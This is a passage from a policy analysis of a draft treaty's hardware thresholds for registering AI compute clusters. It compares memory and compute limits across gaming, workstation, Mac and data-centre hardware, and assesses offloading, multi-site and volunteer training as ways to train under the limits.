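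Adding memory to a card can change which limit a cluster exceeds first. A standard RTX 4090 has a ratio of 72 GB, so a cluster exceeds the compute limit at 48 cards and the memory limit at 54. After the upgrade to 48 GB, it exceeds the memory limit at 27 cards. An inspector who relied on the model name would therefore miss clusters of 27 to 47 altered cards. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same type of processor and 48 GB from the factory, has a ratio of 130 GB, close to that of the altered 4090.

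### What an HBM-only rule would miss

If only HBM counts, the compute test is the only limit on the hardware in the bottom half of the table. Excluding other memory makes almost no difference for standard RTX 5090s, as long as officials use TPP. An owner could have 37 cards, with 1,184 GB in total, before the compute test applied. If officials used the 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums instead, the owner could have 75 cards, with 2,400 GB.

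The gap is larger for workstation cards, which have more memory relative to their speed. The owner of 31 RTX PRO 6000s would have 2,976 GB of memory without having to register. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 213 billion parameters. A compute-optimal training run for a model of that size takes about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the draft's ban threshold. Altered RTX 4090s could provide 2,256 GB.

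Older workstation cards would reopen the gap that MIRI meant to close. The RTX A6000, from the same generation as the A100, has 48 GB of GDDR and a TPP of about 2,480, which gives it a ratio of 307 GB. A rendering farm with 102 of these cards would stay just below the compute limit and hold 4,896 GB, more than the fifty A100s that prompted the memory test. The argument for that test applies to these cards too, although they may be much worse at training because they have less than half the A100's bandwidth and lack its fast links to other chips.

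Large desktops are the extreme case. About 113 Mac Studios would fit under the compute limit, and together they would have nearly 58,000 GB of memory, 45 times the memory limit. An HBM-only rule would not count any of that memory.

### What a rule on all memory would catch

If all accelerator memory counts, a studio with fourteen RTX PRO 6000s has a covered cluster. The government would have to list the cards' location, type and quantity in a register, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a card to another site. A broken card would still count until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. According to the notes, small clusters may also have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely. Many artists work at the computer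 that contains the card, so this would seriously disrupt their work.

The draft's argument that few individuals could afford enough chips to exceed the limit does not hold for unified memory. According to GamerTech's *Apple's Mac Studio Gets M5 Max and M5 Ultra Chips* (2026), a post on a retailer's website, the cheapest Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra has 96 GB and costs $5,499. Fourteen of them hold 1,344 GB and cost about $77,000. Three of the 512 GB version also exceed the limit, and their combined speed is less than half that of one H100.

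Ordinary offices could exceed the limit too. The M6 chip in Apple's small Mac mini desktop supports up to 32 GB of unified memory, so 41 of these computers can hold 1,312 GB. By tzakharko's estimate of the speed of each graphics core, the 41 together are somewhat slower than one H100. Chips in the same place count as one cluster even if their owner has never used them together, so a design firm or a university with a computer room could have a covered cluster without knowing it.

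Removing the location condition would not necessarily help, because 26 office computers with 1-gigabit connections could exceed the draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second for all links combined. Measuring each link separately would exempt most offices. But if the drafters also removed the location condition, a developer could keep chips disconnected in one building until inspectors had left.

Some of this over-coverage comes from the compute test and would remain under an HBM-only rule. The RTX 5080, a cheaper gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,600, so a gaming café with 71 of them would exceed the compute limit. The cards' combined 1,136 GB of memory would be below the memory limit.

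### The burden on owners of AI servers

Rahman argues that the memory test would impose a minimal burden, because research workstations, "DGX-class servers (640 GB)", cloud servers for running models and rendering farms are all well below it. DGX is Nvidia's line of ready-made AI servers, and 640 GB is correct for the version with eight H100s. Newer servers hold much more:

| Server with eight chips | Memory | H100-equivalents | Limits it exceeds |
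|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 GB | 8 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 8 | none |
| AMD MI300X | 1,536 GB | 10.6 | memory |
| AMD MI325X | 2,048 GB | 10.6 | memory |
| Nvidia B200 | about 1,400 GB | 18 | both |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (DGX B300) | about 2,100 GB | 27 | both |
| AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | 20 | both |

The AMD server speeds come from AMD's product-family datasheet and MI355X brochure, and the last Nvidia row uses Nvidia's DGX B300 specification. In 2026, a single current server from either company is already a covered cluster, so the statement about DGX-class servers was out of date when Rahman published it.

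Rahman's broader conclusion is better supported. Most of the burden on a company with one new server comes from the compute limit. Chips have become so much faster since the H100 that the newest servers exceed this limit too, so their owners would have to register even without a memory test. The memory test adds obligations mainly for owners of one MI300X or MI325X server, or of two H200 servers. Together, two H200 servers hold 2,256 GB and run at exactly 16 H100-equivalents.

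The claim about research workstations is correct under either reading, because even eight RTX PRO 6000s hold only 768 GB. The claim about cloud servers means little, because the draft counts all the chips in one place. A customer might rent eight chips, but the data centre that houses them has thousands, so its owner would have to register the site anyway.

The published memory figures for these servers are not always consistent. Exxact (2025), a reseller, lists the B200 server with 1.4 TB, but its eight 192 GB chips add up to 1,536 GB, so some of the memory is probably unavailable to users. Exxact lists the DGX B300 with 2.3 TB, while Nvidia lists it with 2.1 TB. The choice of figure would decide whether seven B200s meet the threshold, because they have 1,344 GB by the chip's nominal capacity but only about 1,225 GB at the rate implied by the 1.4 TB total. A rule based on installed memory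 would use the higher figure and leave less room for argument.

### Possible repairs

A drafter could count all accelerator memory and then add a condition to exempt slow hardware. MIRI has proposed none of the conditions below, so their effects are calculated from the specifications above. The table shows how many units a cluster would need for either test to cover it. The altered RTX 4090 is assumed to have the original card's bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second.

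| Hardware | HBM only | All memory | Only memory faster than 1,500 GB/s | Memory weighted by bandwidth | All memory, if speed is above 2 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80GB | 17 | 17 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| H20 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| RTX 4090 with 48 GB | 48 | 27 | 48 | 48 | 27 |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | about 114 | 3 | about 114 | 7 | 15 |

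The rule could set a minimum bandwidth, counting memory only if the chip reads it faster than a set speed. This use of bandwidth has some precedent. The January 2026 export rule limits bandwidth, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* would let inspectors restrict the memory bandwidth of monitored chips to distinguish running models from training them. A minimum of 500 GB/s would exempt offices full of Mac minis, whose memory runs at up to 170 GB/s. A minimum of 1,500 GB/s would also exempt the Mac Studio, at 1,200 GB/s, but still count the RTX PRO 6000, at 1,792 GB/s.

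But the higher minimum would also exempt the altered RTX 4090. No minimum can include that card and exclude the Mac Studio, because the Mac's memory is faster, even though its processor is less than half as fast. Manufacturers could also design products to fall just below the minimum.

Dividing bandwidth by capacity, which gives the number of times per second that a chip can read its entire memory, separates current products better. An H100 can do so about 42 times, the altered RTX 4090 about 21 times and an RTX PRO 6000 about 19 times, but a 512 GB Mac Studio only about twice. However, adding memory lowers the number. The 96 GB version of the same Mac can read its memory about 12 times per second, so a minimum of 10 would cover the smaller version and exempt the larger one.

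**Weighting by bandwidth.** Each gigabyte could count in proportion to its bandwidth instead of being subject to a sharp cut-off, with the H100's 3,350 GB per second as full weight. An RTX PRO 6000 would then count as 51 GB instead of 96. This avoids the incentive to build chips just below a cut-off, but it works against the purpose of the limit. An A100 would count as only 48 GB, so someone could own 26 of them, with 2,080 GB of actual memory, without registering. That is enough to train a model with 149 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion under MIRI's version. Seven Mac Studios would still be a covered cluster because their large capacity makes up for the low weight.

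The memory test could apply only to clusters above a minimum speed, such as 2 H100-equivalents. A cluster would then be covered if its speed is above 16 H100-equivalents, or if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory and a speed above 2. This would exempt clusters of three Mac Studios or 41 Mac minis, while the memory test would still cover every data-centre chip considered here at the same number of units as before. The H20 comes closest to the minimum, because the 14 units needed to exceed 1,280 GB have a combined speed of 2.1 H100-equivalents. Raising the minimum to 4 would exempt clusters of up to 26 H20s, which have 2,496 GB of memory.

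The drawback of this version is that an owner could have fourteen Mac Studios, with 7,168 GB of memory between them, and not register. Under the draft's assumptions about chip efficiency, such a cluster would take about 16 years on its own to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. In a network, each site would add an eighth of the speed of a site at the compute limit. Rahman's run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 clusters with 16 H100-equivalents each. To match their combined speed, a developer would need 272 sites and about 3,800 Mac Studios, even if the Mac Studios trained as efficiently as data-centre chips.

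A minimum speed is the best of these fixes, because it exempts slow computers without weakening the limit on A100s or workstation cards. It would also cover desktops once they become fast enough. Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the peak AI speed of the M3 Ultra, and another increase of that size would bring four Mac Studios above the minimum.

The definition would not exempt rendering farms. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000s are as fast as seven H100s, and regulators cannot tell from memory or speed whether the owner is rendering films or training a model. A government could instead impose a lighter duty on these owners, requiring them to declare their cards and accept inspections but letting them keep the cards where they are.

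## Checking whether training can do without accelerator memory

A memory test counts only the memory that accelerators read directly, on the assumption that a model's data must sit there during training. A developer can get around a memory limit by keeping most of the data in the host computer's ordinary memory, dividing the model among several sites, or training it in separate blocks. Researchers have tried the last two methods only on small models or in short tests, but keeping data in host memory already works well enough to cancel much of the limit's effect.

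### How offloading works

Offloading means keeping most of a model's data in host memory or storage and moving it to the accelerator in pieces. It works because the accelerator uses only part of the data at a time. A model processes text one layer at a time, so only the current layer's weights have to be on the accelerator. Training uses the optimizer's data, which make up 12 of the standard 16 bytes per parameter, only once per step.

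*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) moved the gradients and the optimizer's data to host memory, left the 16-bit weights on the accelerator, and ran the optimizer on the host's main processor. That processor is far slower than an accelerator, but the optimizer's work per step is fixed, while the rest of the work grows with the amount of text the step covers. On one Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, offloading raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion parameters to 13 billion. ZeRO-Infinity, another 2021 system, can move both the weights and the optimizer's data to host memory and solid-state drives (SSDs), according to *10Cache* (2025).

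The link between the host and the accelerator then becomes the bottleneck. Each training step must send every weight to the accelerator at least once and return every gradient. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, that is 140 GB in each direction. A common type of link carries about 26 GB per second in practice, so the weights take more than five seconds to arrive. If the batch has only a few hundred tokens, the accelerator is idle for most of that time.

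Developers get around this with large batches, because the transfer takes as long for a hundred tokens as for a million. An H100 at full speed needs about five seconds to process 13,000 tokens with a model of this size, so a batch several times larger keeps it busy for as long as the transfers take. The software also fetches the next layer's weights while the accelerator works on the current layer.

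### Horizon-LM and later systems

*Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) describes a system that keeps the entire model in host memory. The accelerator receives the weights one layer at a time and discards them after use. To calculate the gradients, it goes through the layers in reverse, fetching the weights again and recalculating the activations it did not save. It sends each layer's gradients to the host, whose processor updates the weights.

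The accelerator memory this takes depends on the size of the largest layer, not the number of layers. In one test, Yuan and colleagues increased the number of layers from 28 to 180, enlarging the model from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters. The system reserved 3.83 GB on the accelerator at every size, and its speed fell by 20 percent.

Host memory, rather than accelerator memory, limits the size of the model. Horizon-LM needs 12 bytes per parameter because it keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights. On one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory, it trained a model with 120 billion parameters, which take up 1.44 TB. MIRI's limit is meant to prevent unregistered clusters from training models larger than about 91 billion parameters, but this single chip trained a larger one with only a ninth of the permitted accelerator memory.

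On a GH200, which combines an H100-class accelerator with 480 GB of host memory, Horizon-LM trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at 250 to 284 trillion operations per second, only 25 to 29 percent of the chip's peak. Quality did not suffer in the fine-tuning tests, where a 7-billion-parameter model solved 89 percent of a set of maths problems, the same as with other training software. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, later used the same design to train a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, at about a fifth of the card's peak speed.

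A further problem is that accelerators in the same server share its host memory and main processor. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a server with Nvidia A800s. One chip copying alone received 15.6 GB per second, but two copying together received only 8.7 GB per second each. Their system reduces the traffic by having the accelerators combine their gradients and return a single set to the host.

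With four H100s, SlideDP ran at 1,800 to 2,000 trillion operations per second for models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, about half of the chips' combined peak. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it came within 1 percent of the speed of ordinary training in accelerator memory. Its prediction errors also matched those of ordinary training almost exactly over 200 steps with a 14-billion-parameter model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model's data take up 1,152 GB, while four H100s have 320 GB of accelerator memory.

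The best evidence about MIRI's limit comes from *TRANSIT* (Kim, Satchanov and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of 16 H100s, exactly the permitted size. With one common way of dividing the data, Meta's Llama 3 70B needed 24 H100s. TRANSIT trained it on 16 by offloading 26 GB per chip to host memory. Each chip ran about 4 percent faster than in the group of 24, because a smaller group has less data to exchange, but with fewer chips the whole run would take about 45 percent longer. This example slightly overstates the benefit of offloading, since other ways of dividing the model made it fit on 16 or even 12 H100s without offloading.

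A test with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, matters more for the rule. In Kim and colleagues' configuration, training took about 4.3 TB of accelerator memory and therefore 64 H100s. With TRANSIT, it ran on 16, and each chip kept 75 percent of its speed. A cluster that MIRI's definition would leave unregistered thus trained a model that would otherwise have needed more than three times the permitted memory.

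### LLMQ and gaming cards

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) used offloading on much cheaper hardware. The software can train or fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB, at 70 percent of the card's peak speed. The model's data take up about 54 GB of host memory, close to the most that a high-end gaming computer has. In a speed test that did not complete a training run, a 32-billion-parameter model ran at 51 percent of peak on four RTX 4090s, which have 96 GB between them.

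LLMQ saves memory partly by doing most calculations in 8 bits and storing the weights and the optimizer's averages in 16. It also benefits from running on slower cards. The RTX 5060 Ti has about a third of the 4090's speed but the same link to the host, so it is easier to keep busy. Offloading also adds less traffic on recent gaming cards than it would on cards that can exchange data directly, because anything gaming cards share has to pass through the host anyway.

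The quality results are good but come from small runs. Training in 8 bits was about as accurate as in 16 bits for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's score on school maths problems from 6 to about 36 percent. Schultheis and Alistarh intend the software for users with little computing power. They estimate that four RTX 4090s would need about five weeks to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. That run would use 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft agreement.

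### Splitting a model across sites

Splitting a model's layers among several sites reduces the memory each site needs, but traffic between the sites is slow. With Llama 3.1 405B split between two sites, this traffic took 21 seconds for every 8,192 tokens.

Epoch AI points out that this problem shrinks as models grow. Doubling how many numbers represent each token doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so the sites spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Compression helps even more, since the hundredfold reduction Pluralis achieved would cut the 21 seconds to about 0.2. A site with 16 H100s, running at the speed TRANSIT reached, would need about 1.4 seconds for its half of the arithmetic, so the connection would no longer be the bottleneck.

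How much the compression would reduce quality at that size is unknown, because Pluralis tested it on much smaller models. The sites that share one copy of the model also depend on one another, so a site that drops out can delay the others unless another site has the same layers.

Splitting the model across sites loses less to divergence between copies than giving each site a full copy, because the same number of sites holds fewer copies. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight wasted computing equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in the training budget.

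### Training in separate blocks

In ordinary training, the software can adjust the first layer only after an error signal has passed back through every later layer. Block-wise training removes this dependence by giving each group of layers, or block, its own task. A site can then train one block without waiting for the others, and the developer joins the blocks into one model at the end.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a version from their company, Spheroid Labs. The software adds random noise to a representation of the correct answer, and a block learns to recover the answer from the noisy representation and the preceding text. Each block specialises in a different amount of noise. To generate text, the finished model starts from pure noise, and the blocks clean it up in turn.

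They trained a model with about 40 million parameters in three blocks on Wikipedia text, one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. Its prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a similar model trained in the ordinary way. The difference is small, but the model is more than 2,000 times smaller than the largest one MIRI's limit allows.

Splitting the model into smaller blocks increased its error. In short training runs of a twelve-layer model, the error was 2.20 with three blocks of four layers and 2.73 with twelve blocks of one layer. A developer who wanted each site to hold very little of the model would therefore get a worse model.

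The company's results include a model with 75.8 billion parameters, but its weights were random because the test measured only how fast several sites could run a model of that size. Toth and Oprisa also say the optimizer's data for one block is about a five-hundredth the size of the full model's, but splitting a model into three equal blocks can reduce it only about threefold. At 16 bytes per parameter, the whole three-block model needs just 0.64 GB. BlockTrain shows that the method can work on real text, but it gives no reason yet to change a memory limit.

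### Fitting a model and finishing a run

Offloading lets a developer train a larger model but doesn't add computing speed. The table shows how long several of these systems would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ban threshold, if they sustained their measured speed. LLMQ's speed is calculated from its 3,400 tokens per second.

| System | Accelerators | Accelerator memory | Model | Trillion operations per second | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP |
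|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-LM | one GH200 | 96 GB | 32 billion | 250 | 127 |
| LLMQ | four RTX 4090s | 96 GB | 32 billion | 650 | 49 |
| SlideDP | four RTX 4090s | 96 GB | 72 billion | 240 | 132 |
| SlideDP | four H100s | 320 GB | 72 billion | at least 1,800 | at most 18 |
| TRANSIT | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 70 billion | 6,900 | 4.6 |

None of these setups could feasibly train a frontier model. At the speed in the last row, 16 H100s would need almost 700 years to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into training Claude Opus 4. But fine-tuning can take so little computing that only the memory test would catch it, and with offloading a developer can do much of it on one unregistered server.

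In pretraining, offloading mainly helps the developers the memory test was meant to hinder, those who combine the speed of many sites. A model with 250 billion parameters, about the largest that fifty A100s can train, needs 3.5 TB of memory at 14 bytes per parameter. That is 2.7 times MIRI's limit, a smaller excess than in the Llama 4 Scout test, where each chip lost a quarter of its speed. If the loss were the same, the developer could make up for it with about a third more sites, whereas Rahman expected the memory test to require five times as many sites.

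The developer would have to buy H100s instead of A100s. Nobody has published a run that combines offloading with distributed training at this scale, but offloading doesn't change the calculations, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce quality. The estimate of 91 billion parameters per site is therefore better understood as the size above which training becomes slower or less convenient, rather than as a maximum.

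Total speed still limits a network of sites. Epoch AI found that, up to the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. The computing used by internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

### Whether to count host memory

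The obvious response is to count host memory too, but AI servers have so much of it that a 1,280 GB limit on all memory would cover even servers with few accelerators. The H100 servers that Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used have about 2 TB of host memory each, so the limit would cover all of them, including those with only four H100s. It would also cover the machine with a single H200 that ran Horizon-LM.

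Raising the limit would not solve this, because no single limit can hold models to 91 billion parameters and also exempt an ordinary AI server. Two servers, each with eight H100s and 2 TB of host memory, have 5,280 GB in total. A limit high enough to leave them unregistered would permit a model with about 377 billion parameters at 14 bytes each. Even one such server has 2,640 GB, enough for a model with 189 billion parameters. A compute-optimal training run for a model that size would use more than four times the compute set by the draft's ban threshold.

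A limit of 1,280 GB on all memory would also cover the database servers that the word "accelerator" now excludes, along with any office with 81 computers of 16 GB each. Counting host memory only in machines that contain an accelerator would exempt the database servers, but it would still cover a gaming café with 27 computers that each have 32 GB of host memory and a 16 GB card.

A condition on link speed looks more promising, although a fast link is not necessary. The condition could single out hardware like the GH200, whose accelerator reaches host memory at up to 900 GB per second. But on an A100 with an ordinary link of 32 GB per second, Horizon-LM reached 37 to 41 percent of the chip's peak, a higher share than on the GH200. The A100 computes more slowly, so it needs less data per second from the link.

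Host memory is also cheap and easy to add. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it costs $5 to $12 per GB in an H200 server, compared with about $20 for HBM. The extra 2.2 TB for the 250-billion-parameter model would cost between $11,000 and $27,000, while 16 H100s would cost about $500,000.

If a rule did count host memory, developers could move some of the data to SSDs. *GreedySnake* (2025) puts the link between host and SSDs at typically a few GB per second, which makes the optimizer's data the main bottleneck. Very large batches reduce this problem. DeepSeek-V3's optimizer has to read and rewrite about 5.4 TB in each step, which would take 36 minutes at 5 GB per second. Each step covered 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. At the speed in the table, 16 H100s would need 34 minutes to do the arithmetic for a step. By this rough calculation, SSDs would at worst halve the speed of training.

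A drafter should therefore explicitly exclude host memory, even when it has a fast link to the accelerator. Counting it would cover a great many ordinary machines, and developers could still use storage to get around the memory limit. If a government wants a firmer limit on what each unregistered site can contribute, it has to lower the compute limit, since none of these methods makes an accelerator faster.

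## Judging whether consumer hardware is a workable substitute

Gaming cards and desktop computers can run and fine-tune large models, but they are a poor substitute for data-centre chips for training a large model from scratch. This matters to a drafter deciding whether GDDR and unified memory count toward the limit, because exempting them does little harm if their owners can't use them for the kind of training the limit targets.

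### The stockpiling study

The most detailed study of the question is the report on consumer GPUs by the think tank IAPS, which dates from about 2024. It asks how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035 if they used them to get around US export controls, and what they could train with them. The researchers simulated the stockpile's growth, reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing. They considered three scenarios:

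- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking worked and the policy on gaming cards stayed about the same.
- In the massive-investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and still have broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the US government would probably react, and treated it as an upper bound.
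- In the improved-enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds.

High-end gaming cards are attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs. IAPS calculated that they offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar, but they do worse in practice. IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price, a card that is a third as fast still does about 3.3 times as much training per dollar, and one that is a fifth as fast does twice as much. But this comparison leaves out the computers that hold the cards, the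 network, the building and the electricity, and a buyer needs more of all of these when each card is slower.

IAPS concluded that China could use the stockpile to quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but that China would still fall behind the frontier. The stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much computing as the AI chips that IAPS expected China to make itself.

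### What has happened since

The forecast about GPT-5 looks reasonable. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums, 100,000 RTX 5090s would need about a month to do the amount of computation Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, and about three months for GPT-5. The largest training runs now use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same cards nearly two years.

Measured by peak performance, the gap in speed has grown faster than IAPS expected. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the same generation. In the next generation, a B200 has more than five times the TPP of an RTX 5090, and Blackwell Ultra has about nine times. All of these chips were on sale by the end of 2025, ten years before IAPS expected a fivefold gap. IAPS was estimating speed in large training runs, where gaming cards usually do worse than their peak figures suggest.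 The newer data-centre chips also cost more, so the gap in speed per dollar has probably grown less.

IAPS had warned that manufacturers had a commercial reason to widen the gap, because a company that can train models on gaming cards may not buy the expensive chips. It noted that Nvidia had already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. The RTX 5090 may be another example, since it runs at half speed when it adds up results in 32 bits. IAPS thought the trend could reverse if gaming cards became the only AI hardware that American companies could sell in China, but that has not happened.

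Chinese buyers have had better options. According to the Institute for Progress, they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when the US government began allowing sales case by case. Those chips would equal about five million RTX 5090s by TPP, or more than nine million by 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums. But the two million figure counts orders rather than deliveries. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock, made about 250,000 more by early March and then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports.

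Smuggling has been another source. Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China. It adjusted this total for false or exaggerated allegations and for unreported cases, then checked the result against a separate estimate of how many chips smugglers resold. Before those adjustments, the alleged total has the same TPP as about 700,000 RTX 5090s, which is comparable to the stockpile that IAPS expected to take ten years to build.

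IAPS said the outcome depended mainly on China's own chips, which it expected to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. That was roughly right for running models. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that Huawei's best chip ran models at about 60 percent of the H100's performance, and the RTX 5090 has 53 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. So a large Chinese developer has little reason to build a data centre out of gaming cards unless Huawei's chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented computing all fall short.

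### Practical handicaps

A gaming card has a fast processor but lacks much of what lets data-centre chips work together. Its memory is also slower. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second, less than a quarter of Blackwell Ultra's 8,000.

The connections between cards are a bigger problem for training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in racks of 72 Nvidia chips, where each chip exchanges data with the others in its rack at 1,800 GB per second. Nvidia no longer puts such links on its gaming cards, so they have to exchange data through the host computer, at no more than about 128 GB per second. Between racks, each of Beam's chips had a connection of 400 gigabits per second, 5,000 times as fast as a home connection of 80 megabits per second.

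Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same work. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts and an H100 up to 700, but matching 16 H100s at 16-bit training with 32-bit sums takes 76 RTX 5090s. Those 76 cards would draw about 44 kilowatts, and the 16 H100s about 11. Gaming cards also take up more room, because most are thick and have fans designed for a desktop case, whereas data-centre servers pack their chips tightly and cool them together.

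Error correction matters more as a cluster grows. Data-centre chips store extra bits to detect and repair memory errors, while gaming cards generally have weaker protection. A single error rarely matters in a game, but errors become routine in a training run that lasts months on thousands of cards, and a bad one can corrupt the model's parameters without any visible failure.

Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of gaming cards in data centres. IAPS recommended that manufacturers void the warranties of cards used that way and refuse to support their owners. That would discourage a company with its own engineers less than one that needs Nvidia's help. IAPS judged the practical problems manageable with a lot of engineering work. It expected that gaming cards would then be only somewhat slower in practice, mainly because of their lower peak speed and memory bandwidth.

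### Pluralis's runs on volunteers' computers

Pluralis Research has done some of that engineering for the hardest case, where the cards are in different homes. In 2025 it invited the public to help train Node0-7.5B, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part over three weeks. As in the later Pluralis-8B run, each GPU held only one part of the model, called a stage. Several GPUs held copies of each stage, so training could continue when one dropped out.

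Without compression, the run would have been far too slow. In Snewin's example, sending one 4,096-token sequence from one stage to the next takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and passing it through the whole model takes about 3 minutes. Training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis's hundredfold compression cut each transfer to about 0.05 seconds.

Some volunteers used an older GPU, the T4, which took about five times as long to process a batch as an RTX 3090. A newcomer had to download 2.4 GB of data before joining. GPUs dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only a tenth of the others holding the same stage. Pluralis let training continue and periodically averaged a small part of the parameters to keep the copies from drifting apart. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, so the method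 worked, but the run was small.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the amount of text in each of the company's runs, so the standard formula gives the amount of computing each one used. The estimate for Beam assumes that its 6,144 Blackwell Ultra chips ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed throughout the 21.9-day main training run.

| Run | Date | Computing | Compared with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
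| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | about 1/600 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP | about 1/200 |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP | about 1/36 |
| Beam | 2026 | about 10^25 FLOP | about 10 times |

Averaged over three weeks, Node0 performed about 900 trillion operations per second, slightly less than the peak speed of one H100. Two or three H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of peak could have done the same work in that time. Many of the 1,700 GPUs were probably connected for only part of the run, and some people contributed very little. According to Snewin, only 78 of the 303 participants contributed more than 10^18 operations each, an amount that an H100 at full speed performs in 17 minutes.

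Pluralis-8B used about 17 times as much computing as Node0, but volunteers may not have supplied most of the increase. At one point during the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed 61 connected machines with about the combined speed of 29 H100s. Pluralis itself operated 92 percent of that computing power, and outside contributors supplied the rest, a little more than two H100s' worth. The share may have been different at other times. Still, the run is better evidence that training works over slow connections than that the public will supply enough hardware.

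These accounts come from Pluralis, which wants decentralised training to succeed. Even so, Snewin concedes that decentralised training has a long way to go before it can compete with training in data centres.

### Macs in reinforcement learning

Desktops with unified memory are more useful in reinforcement learning, because most of the work is running the model. Beam's reinforcement learning used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate attempts at tasks for every chip that adjusted the parameters. Each computer that generates attempts can work alone, so it doesn't need a fast link to the others.

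Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a test that Pluralis finished in July 2026. Fourteen Macs in four countries ran LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, which tried to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of paper abstracts. The Macs sent these attempts over ordinary internet connections to a single B200, which used them to train the model. The model's single-attempt accuracy on new questions rose from 29 to 63 percent.

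The Macs needed the latest version of the model about every ten minutes. They stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers, which take up 9 GB, and downloading that much over a home connection would take about ten minutes. But an 8-bit parameter can take only 256 values, and most adjustments in reinforcement learning are too small to move it from one value to the next. In a typical update, only 0.55 percent of the parameters changed. The B200 sent just those, about 82 MB, which takes around seven seconds to download.

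The Macs therefore always ran a slightly old version of the model. The training software discarded attempts from more than three versions back. It also excluded individual words if the Mac and the B200 computed very different probabilities for them and training on them would have widened the difference. Thirteen or fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy.

A larger model would be harder to handle this way, because every Mac has to hold the whole model. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 336 GB with 4-bit parameters, so each participant would need something like the 512 GB Mac Studio. The data-centre part would also need more accelerator memory, up to 9.4 TB. Desktops can therefore replace data-centre chips for running the model, but not for adjusting it.

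### Cards with enlarged memory

According to news reports that IAPS cites, the Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards also reshape some of them for use in data centres, and Chinese resellers have stockpiled the modified cards. This shows that a trade in them exists, but a regulator would need sales records or inspections to find out how large it is.

Demand for RTX 4090s with added memory makes sense because QLoRA needs 48 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, twice what the standard card holds. Buyers who can get workstation cards have less need for modified ones, since the RTX PRO 6000 comes with 96 GB. Modified cards are therefore likely to matter most in countries where export controls restrict the alternatives.

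### Price per gigabyte

Consumer hardware offers much cheaper memory than data-centre chips, but not always cheaper computing. In 2025, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, put the cost of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, which is at least $30,000 each. The table compares that price per chip with the RTX 5090's launch price, a rough 2025 retail price for the RTX PRO 6000, and the 2026 price of the cheapest Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra. The last column divides each price by the chip's TPP in H100-equivalents.

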